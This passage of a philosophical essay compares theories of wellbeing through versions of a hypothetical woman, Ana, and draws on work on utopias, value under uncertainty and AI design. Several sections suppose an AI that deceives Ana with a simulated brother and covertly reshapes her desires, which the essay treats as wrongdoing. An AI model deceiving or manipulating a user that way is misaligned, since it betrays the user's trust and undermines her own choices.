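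Hurka's account is favorable to someone who has an AI, because she can turn almost anything into a game by refusing help. Suits imagines William Seeker, who works on scientific problems that others have already solved. He could look up the answers but chooses not to, as people do with a crossword. Ana could likewise write her novel under a rule against asking the AI, and her effort and skill would be real.

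Unlike a ball in a hole, a good book is worth having, so her novel would also be better than a game in one respect. But the AI could have provided an equally good book, so the world doesn't depend on her for it. That matters more for projects such as medical research. Today, a researcher who spends thirty years finding a treatment for a disease achieves something great and greatly benefits other people. Once an AI can find the treatment in an afternoon, it would be deeply wrong to withhold it so that somebody could have the achievement. Patients gain enormously, and the researcher can still solve the problem as Seeker would, but she can no longer save lives by doing so.

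Suits saw that people might mind this. At the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people discover that all their work is really play and decide that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. If they are right, achieving something nobody needs is worth much less than Hurka thinks. The popularity of hobbies suggests they are partly wrong, although most people with hobbies today also have someone who relies on them.

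Climbing Everest raises a different difficulty, because the danger is part of why some climbers value it. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the machines don't operate, so that someone who falls into a crevasse really dies. Astral Codex Ten supports the idea but raises the question of what should happen if the dying climber changes her mind and calls for help. Most achievements don't require this kind of danger. Ana can spend three years on her novel and fail without ever being physically at risk.

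### If human nature can be changed

Bostrom goes further and supposes that human nature itself becomes "fully malleable". This threatens the advantage that perfectionists had over desire theorists when the AI had altered Ana's wants but not her capacities. Suppose the AI now alters her capacities too, removing her need for company and her ability to persist at anything for more than an hour, and making her extraordinarily good at noticing the warmth of water.

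A perfectionist could judge her by the human nature she was born with. She would then count as badly stunted, which seems right. But if the AI had given her a new sense, or a capacity for a kind of love no human has felt, exercising it would add nothing to her wellbeing, because it isn't part of human nature. If the perfectionist judges her by her new nature, using the new sense would add to her wellbeing, but so would the bath. An AI could then give anyone a perfect life by giving them a nature that is easy to perfect. This choice parallels the earlier one between original wants and present wants.

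Objective-list theorists can partly avoid the choice, because they needn't appeal to human nature. Reichlin says that some other animals have friendships, which presumably make their lives better too. If knowledge and friendship are good for any creature that can have them, then a changed Ana with new ways of knowing or loving gains from them, and making her better at noticing warm water adds little. A changed Ana who can't form friendships is a harder case, because we don't usually say that an oyster is badly off for having no friends, and someone might say the same of her. Unlike an oyster, though, Ana had a brother and was able to love him, so she has lost that good even if her new nature doesn't require it.

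## Hybrid theories: enjoying what is worth having

A hedonist judges the reshaped Ana's evenings by how much she enjoys them, and an objective-list theorist by what they contain. Hybrid theorists think the two must be combined, so that what matters is whether she enjoys things that are worth having.

### A whole worth more than its parts

Parfit explains how hedonists may have reached the wrong conclusion. They take a supposed good, such as knowledge, and ask whether it would be worth anything to someone who didn't enjoy it and didn't want it to continue. They answer that it wouldn't, and infer that all the value comes from the enjoyment. This follows only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. If it isn't, knowledge and enjoyment might each have little or no value alone but a great deal together.

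Parfit took this idea from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who called such wholes organic unities. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, describes how Moore applied it to beauty. Moore thought that a beautiful world would be better than a heap of filth even if nobody ever saw either, but that beauty without an observer was worth very little. He didn't think pleasure was worth much by itself either, yet he counted the enjoyment of beautiful things among the greatest goods. In Mathison's example, a good thing and a positive attitude towards it might each be worth 1 alone, but together they might be worth 20 rather than 2.

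### Four versions

In Kagan's 2009 version, people are well off if they have objective goods in their lives and enjoy having them. He distinguishes being well off from having a life that goes well. If Ana knew a lot about literature but didn't enjoy that knowledge, it might make her life better without making *her* any better off. Kagan is also open to counting goods that don't belong to the person. Someone who admires a grove of redwoods, for example, might be better off for enjoying their beauty.

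The philosopher Robert Adams holds that wellbeing is the enjoyment of the excellent. In *Hybrid Theories*, Woodard repeats Adams's example of a woman who swims the English Channel. She may be cold, tired and anxious for most of the swim, but she can still enjoy her achievement afterwards. It is hard to say how long after the swim the enjoyment can come and still count towards her wellbeing.

Susan Wolf's theory is about meaning, which she considers one part of a good life. She thinks meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", that is, when someone is actively engaged in a worthwhile project. People who are fascinated by something worthless lack meaning, and so do people whose valuable work bores them. Joseph Raz thinks wellbeing consists mainly of achieving worthwhile goals, and that the success has to come through the person's own efforts.

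These theorists would probably disagree about plain Ana's novel. She enjoys reading a good book, so Kagan and Adams can count that in her favour. But she had wanted to write one, and Raz wouldn't credit her with achieving that goal, because the AI did the writing. Wolf could give her some credit for being absorbed in the book as a reader, though probably less than if she had written it.

### The pleasure has to be in the good thing

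If you read a fine poem while eating chocolate and enjoy only the chocolate, you have both poetry and pleasure, but no pleasure in the poetry. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, uses this case to separate two requirements that hybrid theorists have sometimes conflated. One is that the person has both the good thing and pleasure, and the other is that the pleasure is *in* the good thing. The pleasure must also be in whatever makes the thing good, so being pleased to read poetry only because it will impress someone you fancy doesn't count either.

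Kagan adds that the good thing should cause the pleasure. So an AI can't provide the combination just by making Ana feel wonderful whenever her brother calls. If the feeling comes from a drug, or from the bath she is sitting in, she has company and pleasure but isn't enjoying the company.

### The same life under four structures

We can now compare four ways of combining pleasure with objective goods. Let P be a person's total pleasure and G the total value of her objective goods. To find the matched amount, M, we take the smaller of each good's value and the pleasure she takes in it, then add up the results.

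- **Simple addition:** wellbeing = P + G
- **Balancing:** wellbeing = √P + √G
- **Moderate hybrid:** wellbeing = P + G + M
- **Radical hybrid:** wellbeing = 3 × M

Hurka describes all four structures, but these formulas are only simple illustrations. The square roots make each extra unit of a good count for less, so a unit of the scarcer good counts for more. The moderate hybrid adds a bonus for the combination. The radical hybrid gives a matched pair the same 3 points as the moderate hybrid, but gives nothing for pleasure or goods without a match.

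Suppose that in one year reshaped Ana gets 100 units of pleasure and 4 units of objective goods, which come from solving puzzles and are fully enjoyed. Plain Ana also gets 100 units of pleasure, because we assumed that she feels equally good. But she has 36 units of objective goods, mainly her brother's friendship, and she fully enjoys those too. In a third life, the AI makes reshaped Ana's baths so blissful that her total pleasure doubles to 200 units, while her objective goods stay at 4.

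| Structure | Reshaped | Reshaped, pleasure doubled | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 104 | 204 | 136 |
| Balancing | 12 | 16.1 | 16 |
| Moderate hybrid | 108 | 208 | 172 |
| Radical hybrid | 12 | 12 | 108 |

The structures use different scales, so we can compare scores only within a row. Plain Ana does better than reshaped Ana on all four structures, but on the first three the AI can reverse this by giving reshaped Ana more pleasure. This takes more than 32 extra units on simple addition, more than 64 on the moderate hybrid and more than 96 on balancing. On the radical hybrid no amount is enough, because the extra pleasure isn't pleasure in anything worth having.

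Balancing does give the AI a reason to offer Ana something else first. Because she has so few objective goods, a small increase in them would raise her score about five times as much as an equal increase in her pleasure. Hurka thinks that under balancing, the best life available to most people in most circumstances will contain both pleasure and objective goods. He accepts that an immense amount of pleasure could still make up for having no objective goods. For most people that possibility is only theoretical, but it might not be for someone whose AI could produce pleasure easily.

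None of the four structures distinguishes reshaped Ana from informed Ana unless we count autonomy as one of the goods. Even then, on the radical hybrid, informed Ana gains nothing from making her own choice unless she is glad she made it.

### Is one element really worth nothing?

On the radical hybrid, the blissful baths don't add to wellbeing, but the theory also has very harsh implications in other cases. Brad Hooker imagines a man called Ajay who already has some success in worthwhile goals. Somebody introduces him to a drink that he can savour each night before bed. Surely this makes him a little better off, even though the drink has nothing to do with his goals. Alexander Sarch gives the reverse case, of a man who can't feel pleasure or pain because of a genetic condition but achieves remarkable things. The radical hybrid implies that he would have been just as well off watching paint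 dry.

Suppose the AI simulates everything Deceived Ana cares about, so that all her pleasure is in things that don't exist. Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, points out that if only pleasure in objective goods counts, a life of purely false pleasure is no better for someone than never having lived. He finds this implausible, and most people would probably choose the false pleasure over nothing.

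We might say instead that the goods themselves make Ana better off, but only once she enjoys them. Fanciullo objects that this leaves the role of enjoyment unclear. If pleasure has no value of its own, it is odd that knowledge should have value only when someone enjoys it, since the knowledge is the same either way. One repair he considers is to count every pleasure, but to count it for more when its object is worth more. This gives up the radical structure and resembles the hedonist's adjustment for worth.

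Woodard sets out three replies for someone who wants to keep the radical structure. The first is to reject the intuitions about Ajay and the others, as a hedonist rejects the intuition that an achievement nobody enjoys is good for the person who achieved it. The second is to say that the intuitions are about another kind of value, as Kagan does when he distinguishes how well off a person is from how well their life goes. The third is to find a worthwhile object for the pleasure. Adams suggests that enjoying a physical pleasure is normally a way of enjoying healthy life, which he thinks is excellent, and Kagan suggests that the person might be enjoying the goodness of their own body.

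The third reply would let Ajay's drink count toward his wellbeing, but it would also let reshaped Ana's baths count somewhat toward hers. The more ordinary pleasures the radical theorist counts in this way, the less the theory differs from hedonism in what it implies about Ana's life. Under the formula above, the baths can't add more than the value of the healthy body she is enjoying. But the formula was only an illustration, and a radical theorist would have to argue for such a limit.

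Heathwood raises a different problem, in which you want to reward a friend with a concert. She would be ecstatic to hear Madonna and would only mildly enjoy Miles Davis, but Davis's music is more worth enjoying. If the Madonna concert gives her 10 units of pleasure and has a worth of 1, and the Davis concert gives her 3 units and has a worth of 5, then the radical hybrid scores Davis at 9 and Madonna at 3. Yet choosing the Davis concert seems a strange way to reward a friend. On the moderate hybrid, Madonna scores 12 and Davis 11. Woodard concludes that the objection works against only some hybrid theories, depending on how much weight they give to enjoyment.

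This leaves hybrid theorists with an awkward choice. If pleasure counts by itself, as it seems to for Ajay, enough of it can outweigh the loss of Ana's brother. If it doesn't, a life full of harmless false pleasure is worth nothing to the person who lives it. I find the second result harder to believe, so the moderate hybrid seems the better theory, even though it gives weaker grounds for objecting to the baths.

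### Two objective elements

Hurka argues that hybrid theories combine two objective elements, rather than a subjective and an objective one as most people think. The pleasure these theories require must fit its object, as delight fits a fine poem but not counting blades of grass. If pleasure as such were enough, the pleasure of chocolate would do as well as pleasure in the poem. Fit is objective because an attitude can fit its object whether or not the person has any further feelings about having that attitude.

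Painful attitudes can also fit their objects, as regret fits a failed project and shame fits a malicious wish. Hurka asks whether these combinations have extra value too. If they do, pleasure has no special role, because fitting pain also creates extra value. If they don't, hybrid theorists need to explain why fit creates extra value with pleasure but not with pain, and he can't see how they could.

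Hurka then argues that each ingredient has value on its own. Suppose Tiger Woods played golf only for the money, and got plenty of pleasure from other things. Hurka thinks his life would still be considerably better than if he had earned the same money by counting blades of grass. Aristotle's physics was largely false, but he could have taken pleasure in what he believed was knowledge of the laws of motion. That pleasure would have fitted the object he imagined, and Hurka thinks it would have had significant worth.

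Deceived Ana is in Aristotle's position every Sunday. Her delight fits the friendship she believes she has, so on Hurka's view it has some value, but she lacks the friendship itself. That lack can explain why she is worse off than plain Ana, without a bonus for combining delight with friendship. To show there is a bonus, we would have to judge that a real friendship adds more to a life that already contains the delight than to one that doesn't. Few people have firm intuitions about the sizes of such differences.

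Hurka doesn't claim to have refuted hybrid theories, and his point about labels barely weakens them. If people must enjoy their goods to be very well off, a hybrid theory still avoids the objection that objective lists alienate people from their own good, whatever we call the theory's elements. His examples are a stronger challenge, especially to the radical hybrid, because they suggest that one element can be worth a lot without the other.

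Hybrid theories can also combine two subjective elements. Woodard describes one by Jennifer Hawkins, which combines a person's feelings with her informed preferences. If someone feels so bad that it distorts her judgement, improving her feelings takes priority. Otherwise, her informed preferences take priority. All four Anas feel good, so their informed preferences would take priority, and we would again have to choose whether to inform reshaped Ana or the person she was before.

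### Goods that a person doesn't want

Many hybrid theories imply that friendship isn't part of a person's wellbeing if she doesn't want it. Objective-list theorists find this hard to accept. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* (Lauinger 2013) defends a hybrid theory that says something benefits a person only if it is an instance of a basic good, such as friendship, health or accomplishment, and she desires that good. She needn't desire the particular instance, so a song she has never heard of can benefit her if she wants aesthetic experience in general.

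Lauinger's reply has two steps. First, he argues that nearly everyone has a stable desire for each of the basic goods, even if they seldom notice it. He thinks this best explains why people spend so much of their lives pursuing particular friendships and accomplishments. Someone who avoids company may still want friends but be afraid of getting hurt, or unwilling to change her routines. A student with depression may want to accomplish something but believe that trying is pointless.

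Second, Lauinger accepts that a few people do lack one of these desires, and argues that they also lack the capacity for the corresponding good. His example is some people with severe autism, although it is hard to know what another person wants or is capable of. If someone can't take part in friendship at all, he says, friendship can't benefit them, so the theory is right to leave it out of their wellbeing.

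The first step fits reshaped Ana fairly well. The AI has made baths and puzzles more attractive to her than ringing her brother, but she may still want friendship in general. If so, Lauinger can say that a renewed friendship with her brother would be good for her, even though she has no wish for that particular friendship tonight.

But suppose the AI removed even her general desire for friendship and left her able to enjoy having friends. Neither step would then apply. Lauinger might reject the example, because he asks us to set aside cases unless we have good evidence that they could happen in a world like ours. The four-week chatbot trial changed people's wants by only a few points, which falls far short of removing a desire this basic. Still, if the theory is safe only while nobody can remove such a desire, it becomes less secure as the technology improves.

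The objection is also narrow. A hybrid theorist can't say that friendship would benefit reshaped Ana while she had no desire for it, but can still say that she is worse off than plain Ana, who has a friendship and enjoys it. Reshaped Ana's new wants could fully replace her old ones on a summative desire theory, but not on a hybrid theory if the objects of the new wants are worth much less.

### What makes a life bad

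Mathison shows that a theory on which a good life requires enjoying good things has absurd results if it also says, by symmetry, that a bad life requires taking pleasure in bad things. Truman is furious when he finds out that other people are manipulating him. His anger is the right response, so he isn't taking pleasure in something bad, and this radical theory implies that the manipulation does nothing to make him badly off. Kayla is deeply sad when her beloved dog dies. Her sadness is fitting too, so the theory implies that her life is no worse.

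If the AI confessed to Ana after reshaping her, and she was outraged, the radical theory would imply that her outrage stopped the manipulation from being bad for her.

The radical theory also makes how bad a pleasure is for someone depend too much on whether the bad thing they enjoy is real. Mathison imagines a vicious Romeo who sees Juliet asleep, thinks she is dead and is delighted. On the radical theory, his delight is bad for him only if she really is dead.

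Kagan avoids some of these results by holding that pain is always bad for the person who feels it. That seems right about Kayla, but Mathison points out that it abandons the radical structure, since pain would then be bad by itself. The moderate hybrid does better, because manipulation can be bad for Truman whether or not he minds. But it implies that a bad thing and pleasure in it are worse together than their separate values added up. Mathison considers a woman who takes pleasure in her unjustified belief that climate change is a myth. If the belief and the pleasure are each worth −10, he has no clear intuition that together they are worse than −20.

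He suggests that hybrid theorists could keep the bonus for good combinations and simply add up the bad things. This repair is sensible, but it means a theory can be right about what makes lives good and still need a separate account of what makes them bad.

### When either element is enough

The cases of Ajay and the man who can't feel pleasure suggest a theory that counts more things as good for a person. *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden 2017) proposes that something is good for a person if she cares about it enough and in the right way, or if it has the right kind of value independently of anyone's attitudes, or both. On this view, reshaped Ana's series and baths are good for her because she cares about them. Her brother's friendship would also be good for her, even though she no longer cares about it.

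The theory therefore counts both what the steering gave Ana and what it took away, but the definition doesn't specify how to weigh them. On the earlier figures, steering raised her score for satisfied wants from 0 to 40. If we add the value of friendship to that score and ignore her other goods, she is worse off only if the friendship was worth more than 40 apart from her wanting it. Satisfying enough small new wants could outweigh the friendship, whatever fixed value we gave it. Van Weelden's theory avoids the harsh judgements of the radical hybrid, but it shares this problem with summative desire theories.

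Wall and Sobel (2025) examine what they call hybrid goods, whose value comes partly from features that make them worth having and partly from a liking that nothing about them calls for, as when someone simply prefers one flavour to another. They discuss friendship as well as Rawls's grass-counter. Ana's brother may be no kinder or funnier than many other people, but she was especially fond of him, and that fondness could have made his friendship better for her than an equally good friendship with somebody else.

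Hybrid goods also matter when we choose between good things that we can't rank. Suppose writing a novel and learning the cello would both be excellent for Ana, and neither is better than the other. If liking one of them makes it more valuable for her, her liking could settle which she should take up. An AI that nudged her from the novel towards the cello might then leave her no worse off, although it would still have interfered with her choice. If it nudged her towards the bath instead, she would lose the part of the novel's value that doesn't depend on her liking it.

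## Where the verdicts differ and how much value depends on it

The table shows each theory's verdict on all four versions of Ana's life, assuming as before that she feels equally good in every version. Words such as "good" and "poor" compare lives only within a row, because a hedonist's "good" and a list theorist's "good" may stand for very different amounts of wellbeing.

| Theory | Plain | Deceived | Reshaped | Informed |
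|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good: pleasant throughout | Equally good: feels the same | Equally good: feels the same | Equally good: feels the same |
| Desire theory, counting present wants | Mixed: she has her brother but didn't write the novel | Bad: much of what she wants only seems to happen | Very good: she gets everything she now wants | Very good: she gets everything she wants |
| Informed-desire theory | Mixed: she would still want to have written the novel | Bad: she would want her real brother | Unclear: it depends which Ana gets the facts | Very good: she already has the facts |
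| Life satisfaction with Sumner's conditions | Good: her verdict is informed and her own | Doubtful: her verdict rests on a false belief | Doubtful: the AI shaped her standards | Good: her verdict is informed and her own |
| Objective list | Good: a real friendship and true beliefs, but no great achievement | Poor: no friendship with her brother, and many false beliefs | Poor: little friendship or achievement, and the AI directs her choices | Fairly poor: the same gaps, but she directs her own life |
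| Perfectionism | Good: she uses her social capacities, though not her ability to write | Nearly as good, unless only successful exercise counts | Poor: many of her capacities lie idle | Poor: the same, apart from the thought behind her choice |
| Moderate hybrid | Good: she enjoys a real friendship | Fair: her pleasure counts, but little of it is in anything real | Fair: her pleasure counts, but its objects are worth little | Fair: the same, plus a little if she is glad she chose |

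### What divides the theories

Whether Ana's beliefs are true makes no difference to a hedonist, and very little to a perfectionist who counts only the exercise of capacities. Every other theory in the table gives some reason to think that deceived Ana is worse off than plain Ana.

Reshaped Ana and informed Ana differ in where their wants came from, and fewer theorists care about that. Sumner does, and so does any objective-list theorist who includes autonomy. An informed-desire theorist might, if they consult Ana as she was before the steering. Hedonists, summative desire theorists and most hybrid theorists give both versions of Ana the same score. This is surprising, because most people probably find the steering the most disturbing part of the story, though they may be reacting to the AI's wrongdoing.

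Plain Ana and informed Ana differ in what their lives contain, and the theorists disagree about which life is better. A list theorist prefers plain Ana's because she has her brother. A desire theorist may prefer informed Ana's because informed Ana has everything she wants, while plain Ana still wishes she had written a novel.

A developer could prevent the deceived version by forbidding an AI to lie, and the reshaped version by forbidding it to steer people. Neither rule would affect informed Ana. Whether she has lost anything depends on which theory of wellbeing is true.

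### Why the disagreement could grow

In *No easy eutopia* (August 2025), part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill consider what this disagreement means for whole civilisations. They argue that a very advanced society that acts on the wrong account of wellbeing could miss out on most of the value it could have achieved.

They think the accounts agree today partly because most of what we can do for people, such as giving them money, education or medicine, helps them on any account. Philosophers also tend to keep a theory only if it fits common intuitions about familiar cases, so the surviving theories are bound to agree about those cases. The essay compares the theories to curves that pass through the same few points on a graph but can differ wildly everywhere else. Ana's life before the AI is close to the familiar cases, but the theories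 can disagree widely about her reshaped life because it is so far from them.

A society of hedonists or of list theorists could make this error. Hedonists might fill the world with "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss who have no meaningful autonomy or growth. If an objective-list theory is true, that world would lack nearly everything worth having. List theorists might give everyone a rich life of striving, learning and friendship, but if hedonism is true, they would be wasting resources that could have produced far more bliss. So neither society can assume that its own choice is the cautious one.

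The inhabitants might not notice the mistake either. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be content with "tragically mediocre circumstances". That would repeat the reshaped version of Ana's life on a much larger scale.

### Measuring value with gambles

To say how much such a society would lose, we need a unit of value, and *No easy eutopia* defines one using gambles. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, which is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. To value any other future, we find the gamble between these two that is exactly as good as having that future for certain. If a future is as good as a 30 percent chance of the best feasible one and a 70 percent chance of extinction, its value is 0.3.

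The essay applies this to a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at any time are wonderfully happy, free and at peace. The essay's summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, compares getting this utopia for certain with a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Most people's intuitions strongly favour the utopia, which implies that its value is well above 0.1. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that these intuitions are mistaken.

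We can score a single life in the same way, with 0 for never having lived and 1 for the best achievable life. Ana's reshaped life scores 0.2 if it is exactly as good for her as a gamble with a one-in-five chance of the best achievable life and a four-in-five chance of never having lived.

The method doesn't suit every theory. If Mill is right that no amount of a lower pleasure can equal a higher one, even a tiny chance of Haydn's life might be better than the oyster's life for certain. The oyster's life would then score 0, although it is better than nothing. The scores also depend on how a theorist ranks risky prospects, so someone who is very averse to losing everything will give middling lives high scores. We can use the gamble only to judge which prospect to hope for. According to the essay, it could still be wrong to take such a risk on other people's behalf.

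### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many futures that sound wonderful have low value because one flaw can ruin them. They illustrate this with a simple model in which a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. In one example, the six factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

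With five factors, the average product is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others reaches only 0.034. The essay uses the 99.9th percentile, where the product is 0.48, as the best feasible future in the model. But it defines the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile, where the product is about 0.64. On that definition, only about 6 futures in 1,000 would have at least half the value of the best feasible one.

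This result depends heavily on multiplying the five factors. If we average the same five random numbers instead, about 62 percent of futures have at least half the value of the best feasible one. The result also depends on the factors being independent. If a society always did equally well on all five, the share under multiplication would rise from 0.6 percent to about 13 percent. Real societies are probably somewhere in between, since the habits that help people get one moral question right should help with others.

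The model also leaves out people who deliberately try to reach the best future, whom the authors discuss in a separate essay. And because no factor can be negative, the model can't represent a future worse than extinction.

The essay suggests that a person's wellbeing may work similarly. Someone with good friends, a comfortable home and chronic pain may have a life closer to the median than to the best. This is plausible for pain, because it makes everything else harder to enjoy. But if we multiplied the goods in Ana's life and her friendship scored 0, her whole life would be worth nothing to her, however much pleasure and knowledge she had. That is even harsher than the radical hybrid, which still counts the other goods she enjoys.

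### Scoring Ana's life under uncertainty

Most people who have read the arguments will not be certain of any one theory. Suppose we are 40 percent confident in hedonism, 30 percent in desire theory and 30 percent in objective-list theory. We could score the reshaped life on each theory and average the scores, weighting each by our confidence in that theory. The scores below are invented.

| Theory | Confidence | Score if the hedonist compares her with happy people today | Score if the hedonist compares her with the best achievable bliss |
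|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 40% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Desire theory | 30% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Objective-list theory | 30% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weighted average | | 0.66 | 0.34 |

In the first case the average is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.66, and in the second it is 0.04 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.34. Ana's evenings and our confidence in each theory are the same in both cases. The score falls by almost half because the hedonist has changed the baseline. Moving 10 points of confidence from hedonism to objective-list theory would lower the 0.66 only to 0.59.

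The 0.34 figure is more consistent for judging how much Ana has lost compared with the best achievable life. But the desire theorist's 0.8 may need correcting too. On a summative theory, the AI could keep giving Ana new wants and meeting them, so the best achievable life might contain vastly more satisfied wants than hers. If this lowered the desire theorist's score to 0.1, the average would be 0.13. All three theorists would then agree that Ana had missed most of what she could have had, but the hedonist would give her more bliss, the desire theorist more satisfied wants, and the list theorist her brother back.

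Instead of averaging, we could rely on whichever theory we find most credible, which *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* calls the "my favourite theory" account. Here that is hedonism, so we would ignore the other theories even though we think there is a 60 percent chance that one of them is true. The answer also depends on how we divide up the theories. If we split hedonism into two versions, one on which pleasure is a feeling and one on which it is an attitude, and give each 20 percent, neither version is the most credible theory.

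Some choices don't require an average. In an example from the same source, someone who is unsure whether eating meat is wrong can eat vegetables, which is permissible either way. Similarly, if Ana's AI can either connect her to her real brother or simulate him, and she would enjoy both calls equally, no theory in the table favours the simulation and most count against it. If Ana will spend her evenings on puzzles anyway, no theory favours steering her towards them over letting her choose them herself.

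We have to weigh the theories against each other only when they favour different options. If the simulated brother were twice as funny as the real one, a hedonist would have a reason to prefer the simulation. The lives of plain Ana and informed Ana already raise this problem, because a list theorist and a desire theorist may rank them in opposite orders.

### Comparing scores from different theories

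The averages are valid only if 0.9 on one theory means as much as 0.9 on another. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* argues that such comparisons are more reasonable when we are uncertain only about wellbeing than when we are comparing entirely different moral theories. Hedonists and preference utilitarians both want to know what is good for individuals, so it makes sense to say that hedonists value pleasure more, but this doesn't tell us how much more.

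List theorists face a smaller version of this problem within their own theory. Heathwood points out that a list with several goods raises the question of how to compare them. Anyone willing to weigh knowledge against friendship has already accepted that we can compare very different goods, even if nobody can say exactly how much of one is worth a given amount of the other.

Giving the best achievable life a score of 1 on every theory is convenient, but *No easy eutopia* calls the equivalent choice for futures arbitrary. The same rankings can be expressed on many scales, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The essay also objects that this method makes a theory's influence depend on irrelevant discoveries. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. On views that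 say value grows with scale, the best feasible future therefore turned out to be far better than anyone had assumed. If that future must still count as 1, a benefit of a fixed size becomes a far smaller fraction of it, and those views would have lost nearly all their influence over ordinary choices.

The same thing could happen with Ana's bath. It gives her 90 units of pleasure, and the best evening we imagined for her was worth 13,500, so the bath scores about 0.0067 on the hedonist's scale. If engineers found a way to make an evening worth 135,000 units, the bath would score 0.00067, and the hedonist would have a tenth as much influence over whether she should have a bath or ring her brother. It would be odd if learning how intense pleasure can be gave us a reason to pay less attention to her pleasure.

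Another approach is to look for something that two theorists value equally. A hedonist and a list theorist who includes pleasure might agree about how good a minute in the bath is for Ana. On the earlier figures, a hedonist scores both the plain and reshaped versions at 100, and a list theorist who adds everything up scores them at 136 and 104. If we are equally confident in the two theories, plain Ana is ahead by 16 units on average. As before, enough extra bliss would reverse this. This approach needs a good that both theorists accept, so it doesn't work for a list like Reichlin's, which leaves pleasure out.

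Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* tries to quantify how much hedonism and its rivals differ when used to compare how well or badly off different species can be. It concludes that assuming hedonism changes the estimates surprisingly little, probably by a factor of less than ten, because pleasure and pain make up a large part of wellbeing even if other things matter too. This seems reasonable for the lives people and animals have now. But a factor of ten could turn a score of 0.9 into 0.09, and engineered bliss might be far outside the range of these estimates.

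The choice of scale can reverse a decision. Forethought compares a safe option, which has a 90 percent chance of leading to the common-sense utopia, with a risky one. The risky option has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a dystopia. The calculation averages over three views about how much good or bad a future can contain. With one scale, the risky option is far worse than extinction, and with another it is much better than the safe option. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusion about which scale is right. The averages are therefore more useful for showing which assumptions make the most difference, and Ana's 0.34 should not be treated as a measurement of her life.

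### A billion identical evenings

Even a perfect score for Ana's wellbeing might leave out some of what matters, unless welfarists are right that only wellbeing has ultimate value. Some losses in Ana's story reduce someone else's wellbeing, such as her brother's. Others might not make anyone worse off.

Suppose AI systems discovered that the same series, bath and puzzle suited almost everyone, and a billion people spent identical evenings. Each life would be as good for the person living it as Ana's is for her, but the world might still have lost something. MacAskill discusses a purer case in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). In a world he calls Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and hardly any two of those lives are alike. In Homogeneity, the same number of people are all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety. This could become a real choice if technology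 allowed people to create and copy digital minds.

MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but shows that two widely accepted principles imply the opposite. The first is that if everyone is at least as well off and someone is better off, the world is better. The second is that if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing, they are equally good. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person, without making them any more alike, would produce a third world. This world is better than Variety by the first principle, and as good as Homogeneity by the second, because everyone in both worlds is at the same level. It follows that Homogeneity is better than Variety, so anyone who disagrees has to give up or restrict one of the principles.

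He restricts both to cases where the kinds of life stay the same. On his own view, we can picture all possible kinds of experience on a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area around it, but the more brightly an area is already lit, the less another experience adds.

MacAskill gives a toy version with a three-by-three grid of cells. The wellbeing from each kind of life spreads equally over its own cell and the cells touching it, and a cell containing an amount x contributes x/(x + 1) to the value of the world. Suppose the total wellbeing is 600. If all of it comes from one kind of life in the middle of an edge, it spreads over six cells, and the world is worth about 5.94. Adding more lives of that kind could never raise the value to 6. If the 600 comes equally from the eight kinds in the outer cells, it reaches all nine cells,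 and the world is worth about 8.85.

In one argument, he asks why variety would matter within a life but not across lives. Most of us would rather have many wonderful experiences than repeat the best one forever, even if we could never get bored. A possible reply is that the person who repeats one experience misses the others, whereas nobody in Homogeneity lives through the repetition. He also observes that the thousandth copy of Michelangelo's *David* seems to add less than the original did.

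A critical response, *The reified referent*, suggests that variety could be valuable because of what it leads to, such as exploration. It also raises the worry that people who value variety for its own sake might widen the range of experience towards suffering as well as joy. MacAskill has a related worry about his own view. If suffering counts in the same way as happiness, adding more of an already very common kind of suffering makes the world hardly any worse. He considers the view's handling of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

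Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* describes the map of experiences as having a fixed structure that determines how similar two experiences are and how much value each can contribute. MacAskill is willing to choose that structure partly because it gives plausible results. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it means the map is not independent evidence that variety matters.

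If he is right, Ana's bath might add almost nothing to the value of a world in which a billion people are having the same bath, but it would still be just as good for her. Sameness across lives is therefore a reason to regret where a whole society has ended up, but not a reason for Ana to think she is badly off.

### Serving several theories at once

AI developers have to make design decisions before anyone has settled these questions. *Positive Alignment*, whose authors come from universities and companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that developers serve several theories of wellbeing together. It covers hedonism, desire theory, objective lists and perfectionism without choosing between them. Its authors want AI systems that remain safe, actively support people's flourishing, and let individuals and communities decide what flourishing means for them.

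This would work well for plain Ana, because learning to write would probably benefit her on all four theories. One measure the paper suggests is whether an AI helps a person complete a task while building the skills to do it alone later. An AI that only gave her a finished novel would fail that test.

The proposal gives less guidance when the theories favour different actions. If Ana is tired and asks the AI to finish chapter twelve, agreeing might give her the most pleasure, while refusing might do more for her abilities. Under the proposal, AI systems would show people such trade-offs and let them decide. This protects Ana's freedom to choose, but the AI still has to decide which trade-offs to mention and how to describe them.

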